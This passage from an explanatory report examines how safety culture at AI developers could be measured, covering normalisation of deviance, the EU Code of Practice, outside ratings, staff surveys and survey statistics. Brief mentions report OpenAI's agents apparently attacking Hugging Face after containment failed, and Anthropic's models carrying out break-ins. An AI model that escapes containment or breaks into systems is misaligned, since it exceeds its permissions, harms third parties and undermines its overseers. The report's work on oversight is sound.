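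There are also far too few companies to test whether survey scores predict incidents. With two companies, the correlation is always +1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. With six, it would have to be stronger than about 0.81 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and research on other industries has found nothing close to that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, researchers need about 85 companies.

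Comparing teams instead of companies would give researchers a larger sample. A large developer might have 85 teams, and several developers could pool their data. Severe incidents are too rare to compare across teams, but most teams will have had some failed tests and could find some planted faults. Researchers should survey the teams first, then count these outcomes over the next few months. They should also adjust for each team's earlier record, because old problems could otherwise explain both the survey score and any new problems.

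### Drifting while following the rules

Even a well-designed study of this kind could miss a company whose standards are slipping everywhere at once. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that an AI developer can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. "Normalisation of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happened at NASA before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before Challenger's last launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe.

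Nobody in this account is a villain, and the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe. Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of such drift:

- pressure to produce, which puts the burden of proof on whoever urges caution;
- false assurance from past success;
- "structural secrecy", where the division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them;
- regulators who grow too close to the industry they oversee.

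They think AI developers show all four. Commercial rivals push each other to launch, and developers use the lack of visible harm from earlier models as an argument for launching the next. Safety and product teams work apart, and developers write and enforce most of their own safety rules.

If this is right, a survey could fail to predict safe conduct even if everyone answered honestly. Staff would agree that the company follows its safety rules, because the rules had changed along with their idea of a normal risk. Each launch without an accident might even raise the score, just as an accident lowers it. A company could guard against this by checking today's launches against the limits it set three years ago.

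Their use of past disasters is less convincing. They examine Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Like Hudson's look back at accidents, this leaves out organisations that faced the same pressures without a disaster, and there are probably many of those. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works and not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in every industry it covered, from railways to hospitals. That makes the idea more plausible, but it also makes drift a poor predictor, because we can't use a condition that is present everywhere to identify which organisation will fail.

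The cases also don't all fit the claim about following every process. By the paper's own account, operators at Three Mile Island had got used to informal workarounds, and what people did had come to differ widely from the written procedures. An auditor could have found this by comparing the two. The Boeing case supports the claim better, because the regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and the regulator's managers had overruled their own engineers.

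Barkett and colleagues treat the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The attack does show that containment failed, but showing normalisation would require evidence that staff had noticed smaller escapes in the months before and learned to accept them. An outside auditor could ask for the company's records, which could settle the question.

They also propose a test that doesn't require a disaster. AI developers revise their published safety policies, and researchers could date each change and classify it as stricter or looser. If a company is learning, its changes should follow new information about safety, but if it is drifting, its policies should become looser after competitors' launches. Researchers would also need to read the stated justifications, because a policy can become looser for good reasons, such as evidence that a feared ability is harmless.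 Because the policies are public, researchers could begin without any company's permission.

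## What has been measured at AI companies so far?

No outsider seems to have measured an AI developer's safety culture as thoroughly as Morrow and colleagues measured it at American nuclear sites. So far, European regulators have described the culture they want, two groups have graded what companies publish, and a few organisations have asked staff questions.

### What Europe asks for

The most specific official request comes from the European Union, whose AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It covers "systemic risks", which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI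 system.

In Measure 8.3 of that chapter, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces in full, companies promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". They also promise that the people responsible for managing systemic risks will take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. An earlier measure identifies these people as the board committee that oversees the risks, the executives who run research and products, an executive who monitors the risks and has no stake in research or products, and someone, such as a head of internal audit, who checks the whole arrangement for the board.

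The engineer with the broken scoring script isn't on that list, but most of the measure's seven examples of a healthy risk culture concern ordinary staff. The checks in the table's right-hand column are suggestions and not part of the Code.

| Sign of a healthy risk culture | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Ask staff what they remember of it |
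| People can speak clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Find decisions that somebody challenged, and see what happened next |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Compare the bonuses of people who delayed a launch with those of people who didn't |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Ask for the questions, the response rate and the results for each staff group |
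| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | Pick reports at random and trace each one to its outcome |
| The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Look on the company's website |
| Nobody suffers retaliation for giving the authorities information they reasonably believe | Follow the careers of people who did |

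A company can leave surveys out because the list of examples ends in "and/or". The example about surveys also describes a good result, not a method. A company whose survey finds that staff are frightened could say nothing about it and point to its whistleblower policy instead. The measure doesn't set a minimum response rate or require an outside body to run the survey. The Code also doesn't require companies to publish the results, since its publication rules cover only summaries of the safety framework and of the reports on each model.

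Such a survey should find that staff know the reporting channels, understand the framework and are comfortable raising concerns. The first two are matters of knowledge, and the third is close to psychological safety. The engineer's company could do well on all three and still launch with a broken test. To meet the example about reporting channels, somebody at the company must also act on the reports, and the records will show whether anyone did.

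### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) currently lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta is not on the list. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025).

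Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act, so the company has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

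The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to be more common than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

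These provisions seem unlikely to apply to a poor culture in itself. The fines are for breaching duties in the Act, and the Code is only a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets them. An AI developer whose staff are frightened would probably face little risk of a fine if its paperwork were complete.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned safety and security, outside evaluations of models, and monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set covered culture. If the answers are insufficient,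 the AI Office can evaluate the model, but that would reveal little about the people who built it.

Still, the AI Office could ask a signatory how it fulfils Measure 8.3. Signatories have to keep track of their processes and main decisions on systemic risk so that they can show the AI Office, on request, that they follow the Code. If a company relies on a staff survey, the AI Office could ask for the questionnaire, the response rate and a breakdown by staff group. Each formal request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company that misreported its results would risk a fine.

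### Dates and tip-offs

The Code's rules on serious incidents may produce better evidence about culture than Measure 8.3 does. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send the AI Office a first report giving the incident's start and end dates. Later reports should include patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The five-day reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that notices late isn't in breach. In July, OpenAI took nine days to establish that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. But the report includes the incident's start date, so the AI Office could compare how long different companies take from the start of an incident to the first report. This would roughly measure how long staff take to escalate a problem, though it wouldn't separate slow monitoring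 from reluctance to report.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Engineers, contractors and compliance staff at AI companies can also report to the AI Office through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The engineer could use it if her company launched despite the failed test. But the number of such reports would be a poor measure of culture, for the same reason that counts of drug errors misled observers in hospitals.

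### Pledges to survey staff

A developer committing to survey its staff would probably do so in its safety framework, its published policy for handling catastrophic risks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared developers' frameworks and used Measure 8.3 as the standard for culture. Three of the companies had no public framework.

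California's SB-53 gives large AI developers a reason to avoid firm promises. They must publish their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of them, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that pledges an annual staff survey with a response rate of at least 70% could break that pledge, while one that writes that it "may consider" asking staff for their views has made no commitment to break.

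Two outside ratings cover the published frameworks in detail. Neither rating's main findings mention a developer that surveys its staff about safety and publishes the results. Developers may well run such surveys privately, since many large employers survey their staff every year. But a private survey can't settle a public argument like the one between David Robinson and OpenAI's spokesman.

### A score for published promises

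In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Most of the researchers belong to SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers. They searched each framework for text that met the criteria. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

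The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up, is one of six parts of governance, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency.

Overall scores ran from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75% for governance, which suggests that most of the missing commitments have already been made by at least one competitor.

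| Heading | Median score | Score with the best commitment on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Some of the governance gaps are relevant to safety culture. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and it scored 75%. Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a related role and scored 25% each, while the other eight scored zero. A risk officer could take the engineer's side against an executive who wants to meet a launch date.

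The scores depend on what companies write. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. If the engineer's company added a sentence promising that nobody will suffer for reporting a failed test, its score would probably rise before any employee had read it. A research team whose members argue freely but have written nothing down would score zero.

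Even so, the scoring can show changes over time that a single staff survey would miss. Stelling and colleagues compared revisions of the same framework and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific, often without an explanation. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standard, the others could use that to justify lowering theirs. Comparing revisions is a first step towards the test for drift that Barkett and colleagues propose. But there is no published list of changes with reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat.

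### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope, and its summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a 34-question questionnaire, with 16 questions about whistleblowing policies. Seven experts then each reviewed the evidence, decided how much weight to give each indicator, and graded every company from A to F in each domain. The published grades are averages of these.

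The domain closest to safety culture is governance and accountability. Its four indicators are the company's structure and legal mandate, how open the company is about its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and the company's "reporting culture and whistleblowing track record". The experts graded the domain as a whole, so reporting culture has no grade of its own.

| Company | Governance grade | Overall grade | Answered the questionnaire | Signed the EU's safety chapter |
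|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | Yes | Yes (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | F | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No | Yes |

Whether a company has signed the Code is a poor guide to its grade. Mistral and xAI both promised a healthy risk culture and both failed on governance, although the evidence dates from two months before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. The experts also asked Mistral to publish a full safety framework. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company can have a framework that outsiders never see. It may therefore get an F more because it keeps its work private than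 because it neglects safety.

The index partly rewards openness, since answering its questionnaire is one of the indicators in the information-sharing domain. The five companies that answered also have the five highest overall scores, though one of them, Z.ai, got an F for governance. Openness is valuable in a company that could cause a disaster, but a company can be open without taking a failed test seriously.

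Meta's grade is the most useful for understanding culture. The experts thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways. They recommended that Meta "align culture with policy". Here the index considered how a company treated someone as well as its written policy, which a score based only on frameworks would have missed.

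But this kind of evidence exists only when a dispute becomes public, and a clean whistleblowing record can result from staff's fear as easily as from their trust. The experts seem aware of this, since they marked Z.ai down for lacking a clear whistleblowing channel even though they knew of no incident there.

A single grade for governance can also hide a weak reporting culture, as an average on a maturity scale can. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that seven people agreed or that some gave an A and others an F.

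Anthropic ranks first in both ratings, but the two are not independent confirmation of each other. The index's domain for safety frameworks has four indicators that match the four headings Stelling and colleagues use, and both groups read largely the same published policies. Their agreement supports the claim that Anthropic publishes more detailed commitments than its competitors, but it doesn't show how Anthropic's staff behave two days before a launch. In July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models dating back to April.

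### An anonymous survey by a nonprofit

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of employees in AI, has tried to ask staff directly. It designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes and the extended one about ten, and people who prefer to talk can book an encrypted interview.

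The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns, and which channels exist for disclosing them. These topics are closer to culture than anything in the two ratings. In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses and had promised a report.

Much of the survey's design addresses respondents' fear of being identified. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI doesn't record IP addresses, and it advises people to use a personal device on a private network.

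Because respondents are anonymous, anybody could pretend to work at OpenAI. AIWI tries to prevent this by controlling where it recruits, looking for inconsistent patterns in how people move through the survey, removing contradictory answers, and including trivial questions that only an insider could answer. These checks should stop a casual impostor, but perhaps not a former employee with a grudge or a current one answering on the company's behalf. They also seem to conflict with the promise of anonymity. AIWI promises "no metadata collection", yet it also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may be compatible, for instance if none of the metadata could identify a person, but the engineers AIWI most wants to reach are likely to notice the apparent contradiction.

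A bigger limitation is that employees decide for themselves whether to respond. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 5,000 employees have a serious concern about safety. If 4% of them respond and only 1% of the other 4,000 do, the survey gets 40 answers from each group. Half of the respondents then report a serious concern, when the true share is 20%. The survey could also understate concern if the people with the most to say are afraid to open the link. Nobody knows how many employees saw the invitation, so there is no response rate from which to calculate even a range for the true share.

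AIWI doesn't plan to compare or rank companies, and it tells employees so. This gives them one less reason to exaggerate, because their answers can't make their employer look better or worse than its competitors. It also means the survey won't show whether OpenAI's culture is worse than Anthropic's.

The survey could still reveal kinds of obstacles that nobody had thought of. If 15 people describe the same practice, such as managers asking for worrying results by phone to avoid a written record, their percentage hardly matters, because an auditor would know what to look for and a company could write a better item for its own survey.

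### Interviews from another era

In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, published a report commissioned by the US State Department. The interviews for it, now mainly of historical interest, included more than 200 people, among them government officials, outside experts and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Some of the employees worried that commercial incentives were driving their executives' decisions about safety.

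This was an early sign that some other people shared the complaints of people like Jan Leike. But those 200 people were not a sample of any developer's workforce, and the conversations took place before most developers had published a safety framework. We can't infer from them how staff at the same companies would answer today.

### The 82% who kept quiet

In October 2026 the press reported a more dramatic figure from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. Mousicos (2026) describes the survey in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. The headline findings don't include how many people the agency asked, how it found them, or whether they work for companies that train advanced models or for any business that uses AI. Unless the agency can supply these details, the percentages describe only the people who answered. A marketing agency also benefits from publishing a number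 that newspapers will repeat.

The question was also broader than the headline, which is about safety. It covered staying quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model would count, but so would an engineer who, for the same reason, once let a colleague's flattering sales demonstration pass without comment.

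With those reservations, 82% of respondents said they had stayed quiet in this way, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity (company shares, which staff often receive only after several years). Nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

Even with a perfect sample, the 82% figure could come from a fairly outspoken workforce, because staying quiet once in a whole career is enough for a yes. Suppose each employee has had 20 concerns worth raising and, each time, had an 8% chance of keeping quiet out of caution. The chance of having raised all 20 is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, so 81% of staff would say they had stayed quiet at least once, even though employees speak up 92% of the time. On the same assumptions, 48% would have stayed quiet more than once,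 not far from the 54% in the poll.

The result would also fit other assumptions, including much worse ones. If each employee had only two serious concerns, a figure of 82% would mean that people kept quiet more than half the time. We can't tell from the poll which assumption is right. It would be better to ask respondents about the last time they had a safety concern and what they did about it.

A survey written for AI developers should probably ask whether staff stay silent because they fear losing shares or being blacklisted. Questionnaires from hospitals and building sites don't ask about either fear. Blacklisting is a reasonable fear in a field with few large employers. Having a friendlier manager wouldn't remove an engineer's reasons for either fear.

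### Sources compared

None of these sources breaks down its results by staff group, so they can't show whether safety researchers and product engineers at the same developer see its culture differently.

| Source | Method | Respondents | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 8.3 | Voluntary promise with seven examples, one about anonymous surveys | Staff, if the company chooses to survey them | What regulators consider a healthy risk culture | Whether any signatory has one |
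| Stelling and colleagues | Scores for 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria | None | Which promises are missing, and which have weakened | Whether staff keep the promises, or know of them |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Seven experts grade nine companies on public evidence and a questionnaire | Five companies, which answer for themselves | How open companies are, and some public disputes with staff | Concerns that never became public |
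| AIWI's survey | Anonymous online survey with optional interviews | Volunteers from six developers | Kinds of concern, and obstacles to raising them | How common they are, or which company is worse |
| Gladstone AI's interviews | Conversations for a report of March 2024 | More than 200 people, only some of them at AI developers | That some staff were worried at the time | How many were worried, or what staff think now |
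| Movchan Agency's poll | Survey on silence in meetings | "AI workers", with no sample size or recruitment method in the headline findings | Reasons for silence that other surveys should ask about | How often staff at AI developers hide a safety concern |

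## Does safety culture differ between staff groups?

Safety culture differs between staff groups in most workplaces where researchers have checked. Hospital managers rate safety more highly than the staff they manage, doctors and nurses in the same units disagree about how well they work together, and teams in one factory can have quite different safety climates. No published survey seems to compare the staff groups inside an AI developer. The evidence on AI developers consists of journalists' interviews, one commentator's impressions and a small survey of what AI experts believe about risk.

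### One culture, several, or none

In 1992 the organisational researcher Joanne Martin set out three views of culture. On the integration view, an organisation has one shared culture. On the differentiation view, it has several subcultures, each shared within a staff group. On the fragmentation view, ambiguity is normal, and people agree on one issue and disagree on the next without forming stable groups.

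The three views predict different survey results when, for example, everyone at an AI developer rates the statement "When a safety test fails close to a launch, my team stops until someone has explained the result".

| View | Answers within a group | Averages of different groups |
|---|---|---|
| One shared culture | Close together | Nearly the same |
| Several subcultures | Close together | Clearly different |
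| Constant ambiguity | Widely spread | Nearly the same, or in a different order for each question |

Martin thought researchers should use all three views, because each can fit the same organisation on different matters. All staff might agree that nobody should falsify a test. Safety researchers and product engineers might disagree about delaying a launch. Almost all staff might be undecided about how far to trust an AI agent that checks other agents' work.

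Many safety specialists expect subcultures within an organisation. Cooper (2000) argues that they form around functions, ranks and roles, even in an organisation with one dominant theme. In his example, one department always assesses the risks before a job, while another bypasses the safety rules to keep production going.

Ambiguity is the hardest of the three to confirm, because a badly worded question also produces scattered answers. Repeating the survey after two weeks helps a little. If people give the same answers as before, they hold steady opinions that differ from their colleagues'. If their answers have changed, either they have no settled view or they didn't understand the question, and an interviewer would have to find out which.

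### Why teams under the same rules differ

A company's directors write its policies and procedures, but team leads decide what to do when following a procedure would delay the work. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, use this to explain why safety climate can differ between teams. Procedures can't cover every situation, and safety often competes with speed, so supervisors have to use their own judgement. If a supervisor tells people to ignore certain rules whenever production falls behind, the team learns that speed comes first, even if the written policy puts safety first.

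Staff also have good reason to watch their supervisor more closely than the directors, because the supervisor praises, criticises and assigns tasks every day, while pay rises and performance reviews come once a year. Zohar and Luria therefore expected company climate to affect behaviour through the climate in each work group, and their data from manufacturing companies fitted this. Company and group climates were correlated, but groups within a company still differed. These differences were smaller where procedures were more formal, since formal procedures leave supervisors less to decide.

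If the same applies to AI developers, their teams should differ a lot, because research is not routine. For example, a rulebook is unlikely to mention a scoring script that counts crashed runs as refusals. An engineer who finds this fault therefore depends on how her team lead responds, and a colleague with a different lead might have a different experience.

An earlier study of army field units by Zohar and Luria found a better safety climate where leaders more often chose safety when it conflicted with the mission. Soldiers' answers also agreed more closely when their leaders made this choice more consistently. Wide disagreement within a team may therefore mean that its leader is inconsistent, which a company could address.

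### Measuring agreement and difference

An analyst has to measure how far members of a group agree with each other and how far the groups differ. The usual index of agreement on a five-point scale is

r_wg = 1 − (within-group variance) / 2

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The 2 is the variance we would get if people picked among the five answers at random. (The squared distances from the middle answer are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2.) r_wg is 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are as scattered as random ones. Zohar and Luria mention 0.70 as a common threshold for treating a group's average as a shared view.

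Differences between groups need two more quantities. The mean square within groups (MSW) is the average variance inside the groups. The mean square between groups (MSB) is the variance of the group averages, multiplied by the number of people in each group, k. If the groups don't really differ, MSB and MSW should be about equal. Two intraclass correlations compare them:

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

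ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

ICC(1) estimates the share of all variation in the answers that lies between groups. ICC(2) estimates how reliable the group averages are.

Suppose five groups at an AI developer, A to E, have 20 members each. Their mean scores on the statement about failed tests are 4.2, 3.8, 3.5, 3.2 and 2.8, and the variance within each group is 0.8.

1. The overall average is 3.5, so the groups are 0.7, 0.3, 0, −0.3 and −0.7 away from it. The squares of these distances add up to 1.16.
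2. The variance of the five averages is 1.16 / 4 = 0.29, so MSB is 20 × 0.29 = 5.8. MSW is 0.8.
3. ICC(1) is (5.8 − 0.8) / (5.8 + 19 × 0.8) = 5 / 21, or 0.24.
4. ICC(2) is 5 / 5.8, or 0.86.
5. r_wg is 1 − 0.8 / 2, or 0.60.

About a quarter of the variation lies between the groups, and the group averages are reliable. MSB is more than seven times MSW, which would almost never happen by chance with groups of this size. Yet r_wg is below 0.70, so members of the same group agree only moderately. The averages can still be reliable because individual differences largely cancel out across 20 people. The company fits neither the second view nor the third very well, because its groups have different tendencies but there is also a good deal of disagreement within each.

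A director shouldn't put too much weight on the exact order of the groups, because the gap of 0.3 between B and C is about the size that random variation would often produce between two groups of 20. The gap of 1.4 between A and E is far too large to be due to chance.

ICC(2) also depends heavily on group size. With the same ICC(1), it would be 0.61 for groups of five and 0.96 for groups of 80. A large company can therefore report very reliable department averages even when a person's department explains little about what they think.

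The index can overstate agreement, because people who answer without thinking rarely use the whole scale. If they choose at random among only the top three answers, the variance and r_wg are both about 0.67, which is close to the threshold although nobody has expressed a view. The index can also hide a minority. In a team of ten where eight people answer 4 and two answer 2, r_wg is 0.64. Those two may be the only people who have ever reported a failed test, so an analyst should look at the spread of answers as well as the index.

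### Questions that groups read differently

A comparison is fair only if the groups understand the questions in the same way, which statisticians call measurement invariance. They check first whether the same questions belong together in every group, then whether each question is equally closely tied to its dimension in every group, and finally whether people from different groups who hold the same underlying view give the same answer to each question. Averages are comparable only if the last check succeeds.

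On a six-item scale about reporting, for example, product engineers and safety researchers might both average 3.8 on five of the items. On the sixth, "We report safety incidents promptly", the engineers might average 4.4 and the researchers 3.4. A chart of overall scores would then show the engineers ahead, 3.90 to 3.73, but the whole gap would come from the sixth item, probably because the engineers took "incidents" to mean service outages.

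Technical terms are a particular problem in surveys of AI developers' staff. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Safety researchers routinely use "scalable oversight" to mean ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, but 58% of the experts had never heard of the term or knew only the name. The safety researchers in turn knew less than the others about some standard ideas in machine learning. If a survey asked whether a company invests enough in scalable oversight, safety researchers would give an informed opinion, while staff who don't know the term would guess.

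Older research shows that it is hard to tell whether a questionnaire works the same way everywhere. Several teams gave Zohar's 1980 questionnaire, or versions of it, to workers in other countries and industries, and found different sets of factors. The workers may have understood safety differently, but *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* points out that the researchers' choices of questions, samples and labels could also explain such differences.

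The formal tests need large groups, preferably a few hundred people in each, and few AI developers have that many safety researchers. Developers with smaller groups would probably benefit more from carefully piloting the survey's wording than from running the tests.

### A hundred and fifty comparisons

A typical AI developer has six staff groups, which make 15 pairs, so a survey with ten dimensions allows 150 comparisons. Analysts usually call a difference significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Even if all six groups had the same culture, about seven or eight of the 150 comparisons would look significant. The company is most likely to report those comparisons to the board and offer an explanation for each.

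One protection against chance differences is to test first whether the groups differ on all the questions taken together, and to look at single questions only if they do. Another is to write down beforehand which differences matter, such as whether executives and safety researchers disagree about launch delays. A company could also use a much stricter significance threshold for each comparison, or wait to see whether the same gap appears in next year's survey.

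In *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on working conditions, leadership, and safety climate*, doctors and nurses differed significantly on nine of 14 scales. Chance alone would usually produce at most one significant difference, so the two professions did see things differently, even if one or two of the nine differences arose by chance.

### Teams too small to stay anonymous

The smaller the staff groups being compared, the easier it is for colleagues to work out who said what. This risk is especially high for safety researchers because there are few of them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched public profiles and websites and found 373 people who worked full time on AI safety, out of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies said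 the numbers were too low but wouldn't give their own.

Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic was 119 people. If that were right and they worked in a dozen teams, each team would have about ten members. If half of them replied, each team's score would be based on five answers. With the variance from the worked example, the margin of error would be about ±0.8, which is most of the difference between a good team's score and a bad team's.

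Withholding a small team's results doesn't always protect its members, because readers can sometimes calculate them from the results that are published. Suppose a company publishes an average of 3.5 for a department of 12 people and 3.8 for its nine engineers, but withholds the result for the other three, who test models for dangerous behaviour. The 12 answers must add up to 42 and the engineers' nine to 34.2, so the other three add up to 7.8 and average 2.6. Their manager now knows that they are unhappy. A larger team's average can also reveal individual answers if everyone gives the same one. If a team of 15 averages exactly 1, the lowest possible score, for "I can raise concerns without harming my career", everyone knows what each member answered.

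A company can combine answers across small teams or across two years, but this may hide the differences it wanted to find. An outside body could keep the detailed answers and tell the company only which problems occur in each broad function.

### Teams in one factory

The clearest evidence of differences between teams comes from a single manufacturing company. In *A group-level model of safety climate*, Zohar (2000) asked members of 53 work groups about their supervisors' safety practices. Members of the same group gave similar answers, but answers differed between groups.

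Zohar then collected records of minor injuries that needed medical attention and depended on how people behaved. The climate scores predicted these injuries over the next five months, even after he allowed for differences in risk between groups and between individuals. This is stronger evidence than most, because the injuries happened after the survey and the data came from records. But the study covered only one company, and minor injuries are very different from the hazards at an AI developer.

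For the engineer's company, the most relevant feature of the study is that all 53 groups had the same directors and policies. A company-wide average would have missed the differences between groups that predicted who got hurt.

### Doctors and nurses

People in different professions can disagree about how well they work together, even in the same unit. *Discrepant attitudes about teamwork among critical care nurses and physicians* (Thomas, Sexton and Helmreich, 2003) surveyed 90 doctors and 230 nurses in eight intensive care units in and around Houston. Of the doctors, 73% rated collaboration and communication with the nurses as high or very high, but only 33% of the nurses rated theirs with the doctors that highly.

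The response rate was 71% for nurses but 40% for doctors, so the doctors who replied may have been the ones who cared about teamwork. That could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. If the nurses who didn't reply felt the same as those who did, the gap would disappear only if just 6% or so of the doctors who didn't reply would have given a high rating, compared with 73% of the doctors who did.

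Thomas and colleagues also guarded against false positives from multiple comparisons. They first tested seven questions on teamwork together, found a clear overall difference between the professions, and only then looked at each question separately. Compared with doctors, nurses found it harder to speak up, thought disagreements ended badly more often, and felt their suggestions were less welcome.

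The doctors and nurses weren't rating quite the same thing, since each group judged its dealings with the other. A doctor whose instructions nurses carry out at once may find the communication excellent. Executives at an AI developer could likewise wrongly believe they communicate well with safety researchers who have stopped objecting. The study can't show how much of the gap is due to profession, though. Thomas and colleagues list status, responsibilities, gender and training among the possible causes, and these varied together in the hospitals studied.

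Whether doctors or nurses rate safety culture lower varies by topic and by study. In the survey with 14 scales, doctors gave better ratings on seven, but nurses gave better ratings on openness of communication and patient handovers. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* found that doctors gave a higher share of worrying answers than any other job type.

### Managers and the front line

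The gap between ranks is more consistent. In *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, Singer and colleagues (2008) analyzed answers from 18,361 staff at 92 hospitals. The share of "problematic" answers, those that suggested a lack of safety climate, was 4.8 percentage points higher among front-line workers than among senior managers (1.4 times as high) and 3.1 points higher among supervisors than among senior managers (1.25 times as high). These figures imply shares of about 12% for senior managers, 15% for supervisors and 17% for front-line workers.

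A front-line worker would give about two more worrying answers than a senior manager on a 40-question survey. The gap is modest, but it appeared on seven dimensions of safety climate and grew with each step down the hierarchy. Managers also had the lowest share of worrying answers in the Chinese study, at 7.45% against 10.19% for doctors. In *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture*, a study of long-term and acute care, managers gave hospital management 3.91 out of 5 for creating a climate that promotes safety, while practical nurses gave it 3.21. Only 23 managers took part in that study, so the size of its gap is uncertain.

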